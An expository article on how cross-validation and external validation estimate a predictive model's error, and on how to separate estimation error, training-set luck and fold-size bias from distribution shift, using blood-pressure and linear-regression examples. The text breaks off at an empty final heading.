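# Separating model-fit error from distribution shift when a predictive model is tested on new data

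## Fitted models, prediction error and new data

A predictive model is a rule that takes measurements of a case, such as a patient's age and cholesterol, and predicts something not yet known about it, such as whether the patient will have a heart attack within ten years. Researchers fit a model to data by collecting cases with known outcomes and searching for a rule that predicts those outcomes well. When other people then apply the model in another hospital, country or year, its predictions are usually worse than they were in development. One reason is that the developers had a limited number of cases, so the rule partly reflects chance features of their sample. Another is that the new cases may come from a population that differs from the original one.

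Medical researchers use the term external validation for a test of an existing model on data from a new source, as in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. In *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2015) reviewed 127 newly proposed clinical risk models and found an external validation for only 32. They compared performance using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. The median AUC fell by 0.05 between the original study and the external validation. The AUC fell by at least 0.03 in 19 models and rose by that much in none.

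A drop of 0.05 in AUC is larger than it looks, because a model that ranks patients at random already scores 0.5. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, which concerns traumatic brain injury, counts only the part of the AUC above 0.5, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 halves the model's discriminating power. By the same measure, a model that falls from 0.75 to 0.70 loses a fifth of it.

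When a model performs worse on new data, the remedy depends on the cause. If the training sample was too small, researchers can gather more cases of the same kind and refit the model. If the population differs, collecting more of the same data is largely wasted effort. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) warn in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that more data from the same sources will not correct a systematic bias in them. The median drop that Siontis and colleagues report could come from either cause or both. The original studies may also have contributed to the drop by overestimating their models' performance, and the 32 models that were tested on new data may differ from the 95 that were not.

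### Populations, models and risk

X denotes the features, the measurements used to make a prediction, and Y denotes the outcome. A population here means a probability distribution that generates pairs (X, Y). The training set D consists of n cases drawn independently from the original population P, and the new data come from the new population Q.

A fitting method A is a complete procedure for turning a training set into a prediction rule, including any cleaning of the data, selection of features and tuning of settings along the way. Its output is the fitted model, f_D = A(D). A loss function L(Y, f(X)) measures how bad a single prediction is. With squared loss it is the square of the difference between outcome and prediction; with zero-one loss it is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The risk of a fixed model f on population P is its average loss over an unlimited supply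 of cases from P:

R_P(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

The subscript is needed because the same model has a separate risk, R_Q(f), on the new population. Nobody can compute either risk exactly, because that would require, as Dockès and colleagues put it, having seen all possible patients. An analyst can only compute an average loss over a finite set of cases, and which risk that average estimates depends on which cases are used.

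Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, separate the fixed rule f from the procedure A that produced it. Given a second training set from the same population, A would have produced a different rule. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, therefore describe a published model as one member of a "multiverse" of models its developers might have produced. The risk of the one model at hand, R_P(f_D), is its conditional test error. The expected test error averages this risk over all training sets of size n that could be drawn from P.

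### Where a model's risk comes from

Suppose that a fitting method can only choose from a certain class of rules, say all straight lines. Let f_class be the rule in that class with the lowest risk on P, and let f_best be the rule with the lowest risk of any kind whatever. Then

R_P(f_D) = R_P(f_best) + [R_P(f_class) − R_P(f_best)] + [R_P(f_D) − R_P(f_class)].

The first term on the right-hand side is irreducible noise. Two patients with identical features can have different outcomes, and no rule that uses only those features can predict both correctly. The next term is approximation error, which comes from too simple a model class. A straight line misses the bend in a curved relationship however many cases the analyst has. The last bracket is estimation error, the extra loss from fitting on a finite sample. With 20 cases, two or three unusual patients can tilt the fitted line well away from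 the best line.

*Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) credits the split between approximation and estimation to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1974). Usage varies a little. For instance, *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) counts the noise as part of the approximation error.

In a hypothetical example, a clinic predicts patients' systolic blood pressure under squared loss, and the only feature is whether the patient has a diagnosis of hypertension. A quarter of the patients have the diagnosis. Blood pressure averages 160 in that group and 120 among the other patients. The variance within each group is 100, which is the irreducible noise.

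The crudest fitting method predicts one number for everybody, the average pressure in the training set. The best single number is 130, which is 10 too high for three quarters of the patients and 30 too low for the rest. This adds 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 900 = 300 to the risk. The clinic's average differs from 130 because it comes from only n patients, and this estimation error adds 400/n on average. The expected risk is therefore 100 + 300 + 20 = 420 with 20 patients and 402 with 200. Ten times the data lowers the expected risk by only 18, and no amount of further data will bring it below 400.

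A richer class does far better here. Suppose the method predicts one number per diagnosis, and the 20 training patients include 5 with hypertension and 15 without. The error from the model class is then zero, the estimation error averages 10, and the expected risk is 110. But if the method also splits patients by the weekday of their visit, which has no bearing on blood pressure, it must estimate ten numbers from the same 20 patients. With the patients spread evenly over five days, the average estimation error rises from 10 to 50, and no other part of the error falls.

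Bottou and Bousquet show in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* that a larger class lowers the approximation error but typically raises the estimation error. More training cases lower the estimation error without changing the approximation error. The excess over the noise commonly shrinks at a rate between 1/n and 1/√n, so halving the part that depends on sample size can take two to four times as many cases. They also distinguish an optimisation error, which arises when a method stops before finding the best fit to the training data. This error is part of the last bracket in the formula above.

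Many textbooks describe prediction error in terms of bias and variance. Brown and Ali show that estimation error differs from variance. Variance measures how much a method's predictions change from one training set to the next, while estimation error measures how far a fitted model falls short of the best rule in its class. On average, estimation error contributes to both bias and variance. The two sets of terms give the same numbers for ordinary least-squares regression, which may be why people confuse them.

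### K-fold cross-validation

The cheapest estimate of a model's risk is its average loss on the training cases themselves, and it is a bad one. The fitting method chose the rule because it suited those cases, so the loss on them is too low, sometimes wildly so. An honest estimate needs cases that had no part in the fitting. Cross-validation gets them out of the original data by the following steps, set out in Carnegie Mellon University's *Error and Validation* (2014), a set of course notes:

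1. Divide the n training cases at random into K groups of equal size, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and run the whole fitting method on the other K − 1 folds. The result is a fold model.
3. Predict the cases in the fold set aside with that fold model, and record the loss on each.
4. Do the same for every other fold in turn, and average the losses over all n cases.

The final average is the cross-validation error. Each case contributes to it once, through a model fitted without that case. The analyst then normally runs the fitting method once more, on all n cases, and uses the resulting model. Most analysts discard the K fold models.

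The cross-validation error is an average over K models, none of which is the final model. Each is trained on only n(K − 1)/K cases. With 1,000 cases, that is 800 when K is 5 and 900 when K is 10. Fewer cases mean more estimation error. In the clinic with 20 patients and the one-number rule, five-fold cross-validation fits each fold model on 16 patients. The average estimation error is then 400/16 = 25 instead of 20, so the cross-validation error averages 425, although the final model's expected risk is 420. With K = 2 it would average 440. Baygin and colleagues likewise note that splitting a dataset in half can make the error look too high, because the model being assessed had only half the data.

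A larger K narrows this discrepancy, and K = n, known as leave-one-out cross-validation, nearly eliminates it. The usual choice is still 5 or 10. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, training sets overlap less when there are fewer folds, so the errors of the fold models are less correlated and their average varies less. This doesn't always hold. Using fewer folds also takes less computing time, since leave-one-out needs n separate fits.

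The notes also give a standard error for the result, the standard deviation of the K fold errors divided by √K. It would be exact if the folds were independent, but they are not, because any two fold models share most of their training cases when K is 5 or 10. Baygin and colleagues warn against reading the spread between folds directly as an uncertainty interval, and it is a rough guide at most.

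In cross-validation, all training and test cases come from P. This is not a drawback if the model will be used in that same population. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* suggests that developers with a large, representative dataset and a sound internal validation might not need immediate external validation. But a cross-validation error gives no information about how Q differs from P.

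### Two forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. A population's distribution is the product P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) describes how common each combination of features is and P(Y | X) describes how the outcome depends on the features. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. In the other basic form of shift, P(Y | X) changes. Real populations often differ in both ways at once.

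In the blood-pressure example, covariate shift occurs when the clinic's model is used at a specialist centre where half the patients have hypertension instead of a quarter, but pressures within each group are distributed as before. A rule that predicts 120 for patients without hypertension and 160 for patients with it has a risk of 100 at both places. The one-number rule predicts 130 for everyone, which is 30 below the average for patients with hypertension. Because these patients now make up half the population, its risk rises from 400 to 600. This increase is not due to sampling error, since the clinic would arrive at 130 even with unlimited data. It occurs because the model class is too limited to let predictions vary with diagnosis. Covariate shift can also make a model look better. In a population without any hypertension, the same one-number rule would have a risk of only 200.

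Dockès and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation in which the new patients were older than the original ones. A flexible classifier generalized well to the older patients, while a linear one generalized poorly. They conclude that, contrary to a common belief, simpler models do not protect against distribution shift.

The dependence can change instead. Suppose the second clinic has the same mix of patients, but its cuffs read 10 points too high. The recorded outcome then averages 130 and 170 in the two groups. The rule still predicts 120 and 160, which is 10 points too low on average in both groups, so its risk doubles from 100 to 200. Fitting the rule to a thousand more patients from the first clinic would not fix this, because their readings average 120 and 160.

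The form a given difference takes is not always obvious. Dockès and colleagues describe a model that estimates tumour volume from a CT scan, where the brightness of the image depends on both the tumour and the dose of a contrast agent. If researchers discard poor-quality scans regardless of the tumour, the mix of images changes but a given image still indicates the same volume, which is covariate shift. If patients who received a low dose are less likely to enter the training data, the relationship between image and volume differs between the training data and new patients. The agent contributes more to brightness in the training data than it does in new patients, whose doses tend to be lower. The same brightness therefore indicates a larger tumour in new patients, and the model will tend to underestimate its volume.

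Yet the dose is a variable that the model lacks. If the dose were among the features, the relationship between features and volume would be the same in both groups of patients, and the difference between the groups would count as covariate shift. Whether a relationship has changed therefore depends partly on which variables were recorded. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), a paper on prediction from tables of data, likewise treats missing variables as one source of such changes, and notes that the original data may then offer little insight into the new population.

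## The error of one fitted model and the average error of a method

Cross-validation tests the fold models and not the final one, so its result might estimate either the final model's risk or the average risk of the models the method tends to produce. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023), in *Cross-Validation*, show that for linear regression it is a better estimate of the average. This matters when the result is compared with error on new data, because a validation study tests the final model itself.

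### Err_XY, Err_X and Err

Bates and colleagues write Err_XY for the conditional test error and Err for the expected test error. Here X and Y stand for the features and outcomes of the whole training set, and the subscript marks what the error depends on. Between the two they place a quantity that averages over the outcomes and keeps the features fixed:

Err_XY = R_P(f_D)

Err_X = E[ Err_XY | X ]

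Err = E[ Err_XY ]

The clinic's rule predicts one blood pressure per diagnosis and is fitted on 5 patients with hypertension and 15 without. The true group averages are 160 and 120. If the five patients happen to average 168 and the fifteen 117, the rule's risk is 100 + 0.25 × 8² + 0.75 × 3² = 122.75. If they instead average 161 and 120, the risk is 100.25. Both numbers are values of Err_XY. Averaging over all the pressures that these 20 patients might have had gives Err_X = 110, the figure in the earlier example. Err also averages over the mix of patients and is about 111, excluding the rare training sets with no hypertensive patients.

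Nearly all the variation in Err_XY in this example comes from the outcomes, not the mix of patients. If pressures follow a normal distribution within each group, Err_XY has a standard deviation of 10 around its average of 110. Err_X, which varies only with the mix of patients, is between 109 and 113 in about nine training sets out of ten.

A hospital that adopts a particular rule needs Err_XY, since its patients will get predictions from that rule. Err is more useful to a researcher comparing fitting methods. People often confuse the two. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, give the example of a paper that claims that logistic regression, as a method, performs well on a problem, but supports the claim by testing only one fitted model.

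### What cross-validation estimates in linear regression

Statisticians had noticed since at least the 1990s that cross-validation errors track Err_XY only weakly. Bates and colleagues explain why for ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared errors on the training data. They assume that the linear model is correct, so that each outcome is

y_i = x_i · θ + ε_i,

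where θ holds the true coefficients and the noise terms ε_i are independent of the features and of each other, normally distributed, and equally variable for all cases.

Their argument rests on a property they call linear invariance. An estimate of prediction error is linearly invariant if adding x_i · κ to every training outcome leaves the estimate unchanged for any vector of coefficients κ.

In the blood-pressure example, one such change is to add 8 to the pressure of every hypertensive patient in the training set. Each fold model then predicts 8 more for hypertensive patients, but those in the held-out fold also have pressures 8 higher, so every held-out error, and hence the cross-validation error, stays the same. The final rule also predicts 8 more for new hypertensive patients, whose pressures have not changed. If the training averages were exactly right before the change, the rule's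 risk rises from 100 to 116.

The proof of their first theorem takes three steps:

1. Given the true population, Err_XY depends on the training data only through the fitted coefficients θ̂, because these determine the model's predictions.
2. The cross-validation error depends only on the features and the residuals, the differences between the training outcomes and their fitted values. To see this, choose κ = −θ̂. The altered outcomes are then the residuals, and by linear invariance they give the same cross-validation error as the original outcomes.
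3. Under the assumed model, the fitted coefficients and the residuals are independent once the features are fixed. This is a standard result about least squares.

So for fixed features, the cross-validation error and Err_XY are independent. Among training sets with the same features, a low cross-validation error is no sign that the fitted model is one of the better ones. Writing CV for the cross-validation error, it follows that

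E[(CV − Err_XY)²] = E[(CV − Err_X)²] + E[var(Err_XY | X)].

The last term cannot be negative, so CV is at least as accurate an estimate of Err_X as of Err_XY.

To bring in Err, Bates and colleagues split the variance of the model's risk into a part due to the outcomes and a part due to the features:

var(Err_XY) = E[var(Err_XY | X)] + var(Err_X).

When the number of cases n and the number of features p grow together, with n/p settling at a constant above 1, and the features are normally distributed, the part due to the outcomes shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the part due to the features in proportion to 1/n². Err_X is therefore much closer to Err than Err_XY is. Cross-validation estimates Err and Err_X about equally well and Err_XY less well, and the correlation between its estimate and Err_XY across training sets tends to zero. In a simulation, the typical distances from Err shrank at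 close to the predicted rates, 1/√n for Err_XY and 1/n for Err_X.

Another experiment used 100 cases and 20 independent standard normal features, with 2,000 sets of outcomes drawn for each table of features. The mean squared error of cross-validation was around 0.05 for all three targets and highest for Err_XY. The design explains the size of the difference. With noise of variance 1, Err is 1 + 20/79, or about 1.25. The variance of Err_XY for fixed features averages about 0.008, whereas the variance of Err_X is only about 0.0001. So roughly a sixth of the squared error for Err_XY comes from chance variation in the fitted model's error, which cross-validation cannot detect. The rest is mostly noise in the cross-validation error.

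### How far the result carries

The theorem also applies to estimates other than cross-validation. For least squares, a single training/test split, the bootstrap (which refits the method on random resamples of the data) and Mallows' Cp (a formula that corrects the training error) are all linearly invariant. An analyst can't get closer to Err_XY by switching among them.

The theorem applies only to least squares with a correct linear model and normal noise. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found that the cross-validation error had a small correlation with Err_XY, though higher than under least squares, and estimated Err slightly more accurately than Err_XY. The correlation was also weak with regularization, which penalises large coefficients. If the model is wrong, the training features can affect the error far more than the theorem suggests. For example, the clinic's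 one-number rule has an Err_X of 405 when 5 of the 20 training patients have hypertension and 441 when 8 do.

The distinction also matters less when the number of features stays fixed and the sample grows. With 10 features and 10,000 cases, the standard deviation of Err_XY in the linear model is about 0.0004, while that of the noise in the cross-validation error is about 0.014. This noise is too large to tell in practice which of the three targets the estimate is closest to.

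Cross-validation also has the bias described earlier, from its smaller training sets. With 100 cases, 20 features and ten folds, each fold model trains on 90 cases and has an expected risk of 1.29 instead of 1.25. Bates and colleagues combine this with the other sources of error:

E[(CV − Err_XY)²] ≈ bias² + var(CV) + var(Err_XY).

The bias soon becomes negligible as the sample grows if the number of features is fixed, but it settles at a constant if the number of features grows in proportion to the sample and the number of folds stays the same. Methods that search for a few relevant features among many are the hardest case, because losing a tenth of the data can change their behaviour a lot.

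### Confidence intervals around a cross-validation error

Analysts usually estimate the standard error of a cross-validation error by dividing the standard deviation of the n held-out losses by √n. They then add and subtract 1.645 standard errors to get a 90% interval. This formula requires independent losses, but the losses in cross-validation are dependent. Two cases in the same fold get their predictions from the same model, and two cases in different folds each help train the model that predicts the other. This dependence makes the average more variable than the formula implies, so the interval is too narrow. There is no simple correction. Bates and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no unbiased estimate of the standard error exists from a single run of cross-validation.

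The paper's leading example has 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which affect a yes-or-no outcome. The best possible classifier would be wrong 20% of the time. The fitted model is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Intervals for its error should have missed the true value 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Coverage was also poor with only 20 features and least squares, until the sample reached 400 cases.

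Their remedy, nested cross-validation, measures how far cross-validation errors actually fall from the risk of a fitted model. That risk is unknown, but a fold that had no part in the calculation gives an unbiased, if noisy, reading of it. The procedure is:

1. Divide the data into K folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation within the other K − 1 folds.
3. Fit a model on all K − 1 folds and compute its average loss on the fold set aside. Record the squared difference between this average and the cross-validation error from step 2.
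4. Estimate the noise in that average by dividing the variance of the losses in the fold set aside by their number.
5. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions of the data. Average the squared differences and subtract the average noise.

The result estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation's estimate of Err_XY, for a slightly smaller sample. Its square root, after a small adjustment for sample size, replaces the usual standard error. Bates and colleagues also shift the centre of the interval to correct for the smaller training sets. They used ten folds and 200 random divisions, which required about a thousand times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. The example with 1,000 features took about ten seconds on a personal computer.

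Bates and colleagues proved that cross-validation estimates Err better than Err_XY. They still built their interval for Err_XY because the held-out fold gives them the squared error around Err_XY, and they knew of no similar method for Err. The interval has to be wider because cross-validation estimates Err_XY less accurately.

In a version of the same classification problem, nested cross-validation cut the miss rate from 28% to 13%, with intervals about 1.5 times as wide. For models predicting crime rates in US communities from 99 features and samples of 50, it cut the miss rate from 24% to 14%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Cross-validation* (2021), the miss rate for a penalised linear regression with 500 features fell from 27% to 5% with 100 cases and from 22% to 12% with 50. Samples of 50 were often too small for the method to reach the intended 10%.

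An independent comparison supports nested cross-validation. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, tested 13 interval methods on 19 data sources, nearly all of them simulated. They drew 500 training sets for each combination of data source, sample size and fitting method, and used 100,000 further cases to estimate the true risks closely. At sample sizes of 100 and 500, nested cross-validation and an older method called Conservative-Z had accurate coverage and only slightly wide intervals. Conservative-Z, which Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003, estimates the variance by comparing results from two separate halves of the data.

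On some data sources, every method did badly under the standard losses. The worst of these sources had extreme outliers in the outcome or strongly correlated features, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left three of them out of their main averages. Capping the largest squared errors considerably improved coverage on those three. The favourable averages therefore describe reasonably well-behaved data.

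They also checked each interval against both Err_XY and Err, and average coverage of the two was similar for every method. They say the difference between Err_XY and Err is negligible for intervals when a method's risk approaches its limit faster than 1/√n, but can be substantial for flexible methods such as random forests (averages of many decision trees) with many features.

### The k-fold test error

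The usual interval has a target of its own, for which it is often correct. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, study the average risk of the K models that cross-validation actually fits. With f_k for the model trained without fold k, and folds of equal size, this k-fold test error is

(1/K) · [ R_P(f_1) + R_P(f_2) + … + R_P(f_K) ].

The average error of the K models fitted during cross-validation differs from Err_XY because the final model is not among them. It differs from Err because all K models come from one dataset, and an unusual dataset will affect them all. Cross-validation estimates this average, because each held-out fold is a fresh sample for the one model that did not train on it.

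The central limit theorem of Bayle and colleagues shows that, in large samples, the cross-validation error varies around the k-fold test error in a bell curve with standard deviation σ/√n. Here n is the number of cases, and σ is the standard deviation across cases of each case's expected loss, averaged over all training sets. The formula has no term for the dependence between folds. An analyst can estimate σ with the ordinary standard deviation of the held-out losses, which gives almost exactly the naive interval. With 1,000 cases and a cross-validation error rate of 20%, σ is about 0.4 and a 95% interval for the k-fold test error runs from 17.5% to 22.5%.

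Bayle and colleagues prove that the naive interval Bates and colleagues criticise is valid for the k-fold test error in large samples, provided the fitting method is stable. Stability is defined using the difference between the loss on a case and the model's overall risk. When one training case is replaced, the average squared change in this difference must shrink faster than 1/n if σ stays constant. Subtracting the risk makes the condition easier to meet, since a training case may shift the model's overall risk as long as it barely changes the relative losses of different cases. Bayle and colleagues list nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and ensembles among those that can satisfy the condition, and they prove the result under a weaker one when the number of folds is fixed. On data from particle physics and flight delays, their intervals were narrower than those from the most popular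 alternatives.

It is unclear whether the theorem applies to 90 cases and 1,000 features. Bates and colleagues note that stability may fail in small samples or with many features, and that it is unclear how the large-sample theory relates to their example. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues class the k-fold test error as a proxy for the quantities people usually want, though they found that the interval performs very well. For someone who plans to use the final model, the proxy is useful only if the fold models resemble that model. The k-fold test error is more directly useful to an analyst who tests those same fold models on new data, as a later section describes.

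### Judging a method from limited data

Luo and Barber ask what an analyst can establish without assumptions about the population or the fitting method. This is easy for a single fitted model, because the analyst can average its losses on cases held out of the training set. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 20%, and the analyst wants an 80% chance of showing that it is below 25%, with at most a 5% risk of claiming this wrongly. About 440 held-out cases are enough, whatever the size of the training set.

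To evaluate the method, the analyst needs to know its average error, Err, over all training sets of size n, and has N cases in total. Luo and Barber consider tests that treat the method as a black box. The analyst may run the method any finite number of times, on subsets of the data or on simulated data, and may inspect the fitted models, but may not reason from the method's code. Cross-validation is a test of this kind. The analyst uses the test either to conclude that Err is below some threshold τ or to draw no conclusion. The probability of a wrong conclusion must be at most α for every possible method and population.

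If losses are bounded and the features or outcomes can take infinitely many values, the probability of a correct declaration is at most

α · [ 1 + (τ′ − Err) / (R_max − τ′) ]^(N/n).

R_max is the risk of the worst possible rule, and τ′ = τ · [1 + (1/α − 1)/N] is barely above τ when N is large. The exponent N/n matters most. When N is about equal to n, the probability is at most a modest multiple of α. Luo and Barber work out a case in which two labels are equally common, some rule predicts them perfectly, and the analyst wants to show that a method beats a coin toss. When N is n + 1, the chance of success is at most about 2α, or 10% for α = 0.05, even if the method's error rate is zero.

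The requirement is severe in realistic comparisons. Suppose a method's expected error rate is 20%, the threshold is 25%, and the worst possible rule would be wrong every time. For an 80% chance of showing that the method's error is below the threshold at α = 0.05, the bound requires N to be about 43 times n. Judging the method at a training size of 1,000 therefore takes some 43,000 cases, while 1,440 are enough to judge one model trained on 1,000 cases. If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error on an unbounded outcome, no black-box test can do better than chance.

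The difficulty comes from rare training cases. Suppose a method works well unless its training set contains an unusual kind of case that makes up one case in n. About 63% of training sets of size n contain at least one such case, so the method often fails. But an analyst with N = n cases has a 37% chance of having none of that kind. Every model the analyst can then fit will look good, however the data are resampled. With N = 10n, the chance of having none falls below 1 in 20,000.

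Luo and Barber also show that a very crude test nearly reaches the bound when each loss is either 0 or 1. The test splits the data into separate batches of n + 1 cases. Within each batch, it trains a model on n cases and tests it on the remaining one. This yields only one loss per batch, but no black-box procedure can do much better. A similar bound applies to comparisons between two methods.

One might hope to escape by assuming stability. Let β be the average change in the loss on a new case when the analyst removes one case from the training set. For a method without random steps, Luo and Barber show that

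E| Err_XY − Err | ≤ 2nβ.

If β shrinks faster than 1/n, the distance between Err_XY and Err goes to zero. The analyst can then learn about the method by testing one model, because all the models it produces have nearly the same risk. If the assumption only limits β to 2B/n, where B is the largest possible loss, the result is just the original bound. Stability therefore helps only when it is strong enough to make the distinction between model and method unimportant. The weaker stability in the theorem of Bayle and colleagues is enough for the k-fold test error, but in general it does not make Err_XY and Err converge.

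This is consistent with Bates and colleagues' result. They compare how accurately one estimate matches different targets in a well-specified linear model, while Luo and Barber rule out guarantees that hold for all methods and populations. A cross-validation error may well be close to Err, but the analyst cannot certify that it is without further assumptions.

### Which error an evaluation should report

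Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, argue that evaluators too often don't state what quantity they are trying to estimate. They propose borrowing a framework from international guidelines for clinical trials. The framework requires evaluators to define this quantity exactly, as an estimand, before they choose an estimator and a method for quantifying its uncertainty. The definition covers the population of interest, how evaluators obtain and handle the data, how they measure error in each case, and how they combine these measurements into one number.

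For trained models, Binette and Reiter take the conditional test error as the practical target, because users care about how well the model they have performs. They use data on house values in 20,640 Californian census districts to illustrate the danger of relying on cross-validation. They repeatedly drew 2,000 districts, fitted a linear regression and a small decision tree, and compared the two by leave-one-out cross-validation. The tree was much better on average, with a mean squared error of 0.553 against 4.02 for the linear regression, but cross-validation ranked the two models wrongly in 75% of the draws.

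The choice between Err_XY and Err explains little of this failure. When Binette and Reiter used the expected error as the target, the ranking was still wrong in 66% of the draws. The main cause was a few districts with extreme features, for which the linear model sometimes predicted house values in the negative millions. Most samples of 2,000 contained too few of these districts for the problem to appear. Cross-validation was nearly unbiased on average over all draws, but that does not help an analyst who has only one typical draw.

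Other researchers are less willing to single out one target. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues consider both Err_XY and Err important in practice, for different purposes, and Luo and Barber decline to rank them. Bates and colleagues treat Err_XY as the target for people who deploy a model and Err as the target for those who compare methods. These views differ less from Binette and Reiter's than they seem to, since Binette and Reiter are discussing trained models. Researchers still disagree about how far to accept an easier target, such as the k-fold test error, when the preferred one is hard to estimate.

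There is a strong case for using the conditional error to validate a published model, because clinicians will use that one model, and a good average over the other models its developers might have produced will not help their patients. The conditional error is also easy to estimate with data from outside the training set. But new data usually come from Q, so they estimate R_Q(f_D), while the developers' cross-validation error is often closer to an average risk on P. The difference between the two estimates therefore reflects a change in both the population and the kind of error.

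## What a validation error contains

A validation study applies the final model to m new cases from Q. The average loss on these cases is the validation error, V. The natural comparison is with the cross-validation error, CV, and the difference V − CV is the raw gap. Neither a large raw gap nor one near zero reliably shows whether the populations differ, because V and CV also differ in other ways.

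### Five sources of the raw gap

Let Err(n) be the method's expected test error with n training cases from P. Each fold model trains on only n′ = n(K − 1)/K cases, so its expected test error is Err(n′). The raw gap is then a sum of five differences:

V − CV = [V − R_Q(f_D)] + [R_Q(f_D) − R_P(f_D)] + [R_P(f_D) − Err(n)] + [Err(n) − Err(n′)] + [Err(n′) − CV].

Every quantity on the right except V and CV cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The identity is only arithmetic, so it holds for any fitting method, loss function and pair of populations. It is useful because each bracketed term has its own cause.

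V − R_Q(f_D) is new-data noise, which arises because the validation study has a finite number of cases, m. It is random and averages zero for any given model, as long as the new cases were not used to fit it.

The shift term, R_Q(f_D) − R_P(f_D), is the change in one model's risk from P to Q. Only this term measures distribution shift, and it is zero for every model if P and Q are the same. It is systematic, so collecting more new cases will not shrink it. It is usually positive, because the model was fitted to data from P, but easier cases in Q can make it negative. For example, the one-number blood-pressure rule did better in a population without hypertension.

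When losses lie between 0 and a maximum M, the shift term cannot exceed M times the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. For example, if no event differs in probability by more than 0.05, the shift can raise a classifier's error rate by at most 5 percentage points. The bound does not apply to squared error on an unbounded outcome, because that loss has no maximum. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026), which concerns data that change over time, uses the bound in a proof to separate the effect of changing the population from the effect of changing the model.

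The difference R_P(f_D) − Err(n) is training-set luck, meaning how much worse or better this model is than the models the method typically produces from n cases. It varies randomly between training sets and averages zero. Once the developers have fitted the model, this difference is fixed, and a larger validation study will not reduce it.

Err(n) − Err(n′) is the sample-size term. It comes from the fold models' smaller training sets, so it is systematic and usually negative, which makes the raw gap too small.

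Err(n′) − CV is cross-validation noise. It is random and averages zero if the cases are independent and nothing leaks between folds.

The raw gap is an estimate of the final model's conditional error, given its particular training set, minus an estimate of the expected error, averaged over possible training sets. It would therefore still include the chance effect of that particular training set even if the fold models had as many training cases as the final model. Sadatsafavi and colleagues make a related split, dividing the uncertainty about a model's performance into a part from development and a part from validation.

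### A regression with a known shift

Every expected value in the following example can be worked out exactly. The p = 20 features are independent standard normal variables. On P the outcome is y = x · θ + ε, where the noise ε is normal with variance 1. Least squares without an intercept fits the model to 100 training cases, and five-fold cross-validation trains each fold model on 80 of them.

For a new case from P, the final model's prediction error is x · (θ − θ̂) + ε. The features are independent with variance 1, so the squared error averages

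R_P(f_D) = 1 + ‖θ̂ − θ‖²,

where ‖θ̂ − θ‖² is the sum of the squared errors in the 20 fitted coefficients. With normal features, each fitted coefficient has variance 1/(n − p − 1). That is 1/79 for the final model and 1/59 for a fold model. Adding up 20 of them gives

Err(100) = 1 + 20/79 = 1.253 and Err(80) = 1 + 20/59 = 1.339.

The new population Q has the same features and the same noise, but its coefficients are θ + δ, where ‖δ‖² = 0.10. One coefficient might have moved by 0.32, or all 20 by 0.07 each. The final model's risk on Q is

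R_Q(f_D) = 1 + ‖θ̂ − θ − δ‖² = R_P(f_D) + 0.10 − 2δ · (θ̂ − θ).

The last product averages zero because least squares is unbiased. The expected validation error is therefore 1.253 + 0.10 = 1.353, and the expected raw gap is 1.353 − 1.339 = 0.014. The sample-size term, 1.253 − 1.339 = −0.086, cancels most of the shift. Moving to Q raises the final model's error by 8% on average, but using the raw gap would put the increase at about 1%.

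The size of the cancellation depends on the number of folds, which is unrelated to Q. With two folds, each fold model trains on 50 cases and has an expected error of 1.690, so the expected raw gap is −0.34. An analyst who saw that gap would conclude that the model works much better in the new population. The expected gap is 0.063 with ten folds and 0.097 with leave-one-out cross-validation, although training-set luck and both kinds of noise still affect the observed gap.

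### Training error as the baseline

Some studies compare the validation error with the model's error on its own training cases. In the example, this comparison exaggerates the shift. Least squares with 20 coefficients fits part of the noise in the 100 training outcomes, so the squared residuals add up to 100 − 20 = 80 on average. The expected training error is therefore 0.80, which is 0.553 below the expected validation error. The difference would still be 0.453 if P and Q were identical.

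*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* illustrates the problem with data from a clinical trial of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. It repeatedly draws samples of 200 to 10,000 patients and fits a logistic regression to each, using four real predictors and ten unrelated to death. A model fitted to the whole trial had an AUC of 0.815. In small samples, the AUC on the training cases was systematically too high and ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. In very large samples, the overestimate was negligible.

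Correcting the training error with a formula may not be enough. Mallows' Cp adds 2p/n times the noise variance to the training error. Here it adds 0.40, giving 1.20 on average, which is the expected error for new outcomes at the same features as the training cases. Rosset and Tibshirani, in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017), distinguish this from the expected error when the features are also new, which is 1.253 here. With Cp as the baseline, the expected gap would be 0.153, about 50% larger than the true shift.

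### What happens in a single study

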